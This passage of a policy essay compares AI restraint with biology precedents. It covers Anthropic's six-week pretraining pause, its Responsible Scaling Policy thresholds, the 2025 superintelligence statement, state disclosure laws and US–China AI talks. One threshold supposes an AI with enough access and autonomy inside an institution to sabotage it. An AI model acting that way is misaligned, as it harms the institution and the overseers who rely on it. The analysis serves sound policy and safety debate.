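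According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No accident or security breach prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

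Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thought slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research would continue. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

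Amodei wants legislators to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland expects that to delay automated AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". Lifland's estimate and the paper's both use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

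Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison is fair if the aim is to delay superintelligence. But Anthropic's stated aim was to improve its security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay dangerous capabilities. Outsiders will need to know in January what the company fixed, and whether it would have waited longer if it had fixed nothing.

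Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, defends the delay by citing the state of Anthropic's safeguards, not any precedent in biology. Like the 1974 moratorium, the delay is voluntary and rests on the unforeseeable-consequences reading of the "playing God" objection. In 1974, however, the whole field stopped the same experiments, so nobody gained an advantage by continuing.

### Safety levels

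The link to biology is better documented for graded containment. American laboratories that handle microbes follow four biosafety levels. At the lowest, students can work at an open bench with organisms that do not make healthy adults ill. At the highest, researchers in sealed suits handle viruses such as Ebola. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, that its AI Safety Levels were "modeled loosely after" these standards. A program that only plays chess would be at level 1. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic first applied the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

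The levels restrained Anthropic through a commitment, described on its *Responsible Capability Scaling* page, to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outran its safety procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and safeguards to match.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and keeps much less of the biological model. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe the protections on existing models. For future ones it has dropped fixed lists of controls as too rigid, and asks instead what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. It names four thresholds:

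- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- holding enough access and autonomy inside an important institution that the AI could sabotage it;
- automating research, or dramatically accelerating it.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and, separately, the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For new biological weapons, for example, it promises protections at least as strong as those of level 3 across more uses, but recommends that the industry make it unlikely that even a well-funded group could get round the safeguards or steal the weights. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and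 the world might be less safe.

Anthropic has made its old pledge to pause conditional. It promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk and it has not. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition will seldom hold, and rivals' secrecy makes the second hard to establish. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, as it later did.

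The NIH also loosened its guidelines on gene splicing, but only as a safe record built up. Anthropic loosened its commitment because of what competitors might do, while its own estimate of the danger was rising. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would break. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

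Safety levels are based on reading the objection as a warning about unforeseeable consequences, so they do not answer a critic who thinks nobody should build such a mind. They could answer part of the hubris charge if someone outside the company applied them. In biology a funder wrote the rules, and a university that broke them could lose its grants. Anthropic writes, interprets and amends its own policy, though it now submits its risk reports to outside reviewers. It agrees that third parties would ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

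### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025 that the Future of Life Institute had organised a second and more ambitious appeal. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it, "not lifted before there is" both of these:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
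- "strong public buy-in".

The organisers of the first summit on gene editing set nearly the same two conditions in December 2015. In both cases the first condition is about evidence and the second is about permission. The Institute had cited germline modification as a precedent in 2023, but there's no sign that it took the wording from the summit. Anyone who objected both that the consequences are unforeseeable and that a few people are deciding for everyone would also ask for these two conditions.

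The signatories also had other reasons. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Mark Beall, who thought that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". The evangelical leader Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, also signed. Someone who believes that only God may make a mind can support the statement for now but would have to leave the coalition once both conditions were met. The majority on the President's Council that backed a moratorium on research cloning was a similar coalition.

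Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had helped with the 2023 letter, told the Institute that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement is a moratorium in the ordinary sense, though nobody knows whether its conditions will ever be met.

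Like the organisers in 2015, the Institute did not specify who would declare that a consensus existed, but it did offer a poll as a way to measure public support. In that poll of Americans, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent favoured the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, used the second figure to claim that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That 95 percent includes anyone who had no opinion.

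The larger difference from 2015 is in which research remains legal. A scientist may edit an embryo in the laboratory without implanting it, so safety research could continue while clinical use was on hold. With superintelligence, building the system is itself the dangerous step, so the evidence for the first condition would have to come from weaker systems. The forbidden act is also hard to define. Implanting an edited embryo is a definite event, but a company that trains a slightly better model every few months might not know which one had passed the threshold.

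### State laws on disclosure and audit

Governments that have legislated have let development continue and required companies to report on it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits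 will begin in 2028.

The result is close to the prudent vigilance that the US bioethics commission recommended in 2010, but the resemblance seems accidental. The expert report that informed SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took its historical lessons largely from the internet and from the tobacco and energy industries, where companies had known about dangers that the public had not. Legislators who have tobacco in mind trust a company's account of its own product less than the bioethics commission trusted researchers, so they turn to disclosure and protection for whistleblowers.

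The scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan had no obvious authority to report it to. Under these laws, an engineer in California who learns of a comparable plan at an AI company now has one, and has legal protection for reporting it.

Disclosure helps answer the objection when it is read as a worry about unforeseeable consequences, because people learn what could go wrong from reports of small accidents. It also partly provides a test for institutional hubris, since it makes companies look for their mistakes and show them to outsiders. But SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. Amodei's November proposals would let government block both commercial releases and the training or use of models inside a company if they present an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable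 because the science of assessing these risks is so poor. The principle of prudent vigilance also left open how to judge which risks are unacceptable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models, and both want companies to remain liable for the harm they do. A federal law that overrode state laws and put little in their place would remove the United States' only statutory restraints on frontier AI.

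### The US–China talks

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September 2026, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei applauded the channel in a footnote. Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

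The idea of an incident channel comes from arms control, not bioethics, and rests on the fear of unforeseen consequences. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963 so that an accident would not start a war. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Human control is a more ambiguous aim. A general may want it because machines make mistakes, whereas the Vatican would want it even if machines made none. Governments can endorse the phrase for either reason, which makes agreement easier but its meaning less certain. The UN's declaration on cloning was similarly ambiguous, but it was at least a text adopted by a recorded vote.

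Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much depends on the talks. Amodei would pursue coordination with China while keeping American export controls on advanced chips, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland believes making them that small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei himself puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland would pause AI research immediately as a sign of seriousness, then try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if China proved determined to race.

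### Why restraint held in biology

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies can hold back a valuable technology for a long time. She listed cases in which they had delayed or declined something useful, among them nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and germline editing. American rules blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), argued that such restraint is more common than people think, because technologies that nobody built leave little trace.

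Their lists show that restraint is possible. In biology, four conditions did much to make it hold, and they matter for judging whether restraint would work for AI.

NIH paid for most of the early work on gene splicing, so it could impose rules without waiting for Congress. Private investors and the companies' own revenue pay for most frontier AI, so no public funder can threaten to withdraw. Control over computing power might provide similar leverage. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in 2023 that very few developers could train models beyond GPT-4, and that the computation in a training run is a good proxy for the model's power. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, so their supply is easier to control than any that biologists have depended on. The United States already uses these chips as leverage over China, and the AI Futures Project would limit how much of its computing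 power a company may use for AI research.

Producing a cloned or edited child requires eggs, a laboratory and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, and several of these steps involve doctors or clinics that could lose their licences. China convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, an offence that existed long before CRISPR. A company needs no licence to train an AI model, and no professional body can strike off the engineers who do it. New York has opened a register that identifies large frontier developers but does not require them to seek permission.

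Few people wanted to edit embryos. Couples at risk of passing on a disease could usually test their embryos instead, so they lost little from a ban on editing. Restraint weakened quickly where demand was strong, as it was for gene splicing. Demand for AI is enormous among consumers, businesses and armies, and developers can profit from selling each model on the way to superintelligence. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without taking the final, dangerous step of creating mirror bacteria, but AI developers have no such obvious place to stop.

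Grace's examples show that restraint does not strictly require weak demand, since many people would have wanted a vaccine against a common, deadly disease. Restraint in that case depended on a regulator whose permission every manufacturer needed. An official with the power to refuse matters more when demand is strong.

**Violations in biology were hard to hide.** He Jiankui's experiment took months and many collaborators, and it produced children whose DNA could prove what he had done. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what happens inside it. Even a company that reports honestly may not know whether it has exceeded its own limits.

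Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how blurred such a line can be. One way to meet it is for AI to have plausibly doubled the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before, with greater acceleration likely to follow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model had not met the main threshold. The next day, Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it told investors that it had met that threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because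 the first concerns a single model and the second the company's direction. But a treaty inspector, or a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise, would struggle to act on them.

### Objections to the analogy

One objection is that the biological examples prove little because countries gave up so little by holding back. No country fell behind by refusing to clone people, whereas a government that gives up frontier AI may expect to lose a war or an industry. Grace replied to an early version of this argument that racing is rational only if the winner gains. If the technology is likely to kill the winner too, a competitor who understands this has no reason to race. The scientists who gave up trying to create mirror bacteria reasoned this way. AI developers do not share a comparable conviction. Amodei, for example, takes the danger seriously and still thinks that careful companies should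 build the technology.

In *Nature* in 2008, Paul Berg raised a different doubt about repeating Asilomar. He recalled that most of the scientists in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many in later fields worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. This objection is stronger for AI than for any field he had in mind, since companies employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model. The state whistleblower laws only partly solve this problem.

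Others think that biology is the wrong comparison because AI is so general. A ban on human cloning leaves nearly all of medicine alone, but a rule against general-purpose models affects every industry that uses them. The Future of Life Institute tried to answer this objection in both its appeals. In 2023 it exempted models no more powerful than GPT-4, and in 2025 the signatories distinguished superintelligence from tools for particular problems in health, energy or education. The distinction works for a narrow program, such as one that designs proteins but cannot run a company. It is much less clear for a general model that can do both, which is the kind the leading developers are competing to improve.
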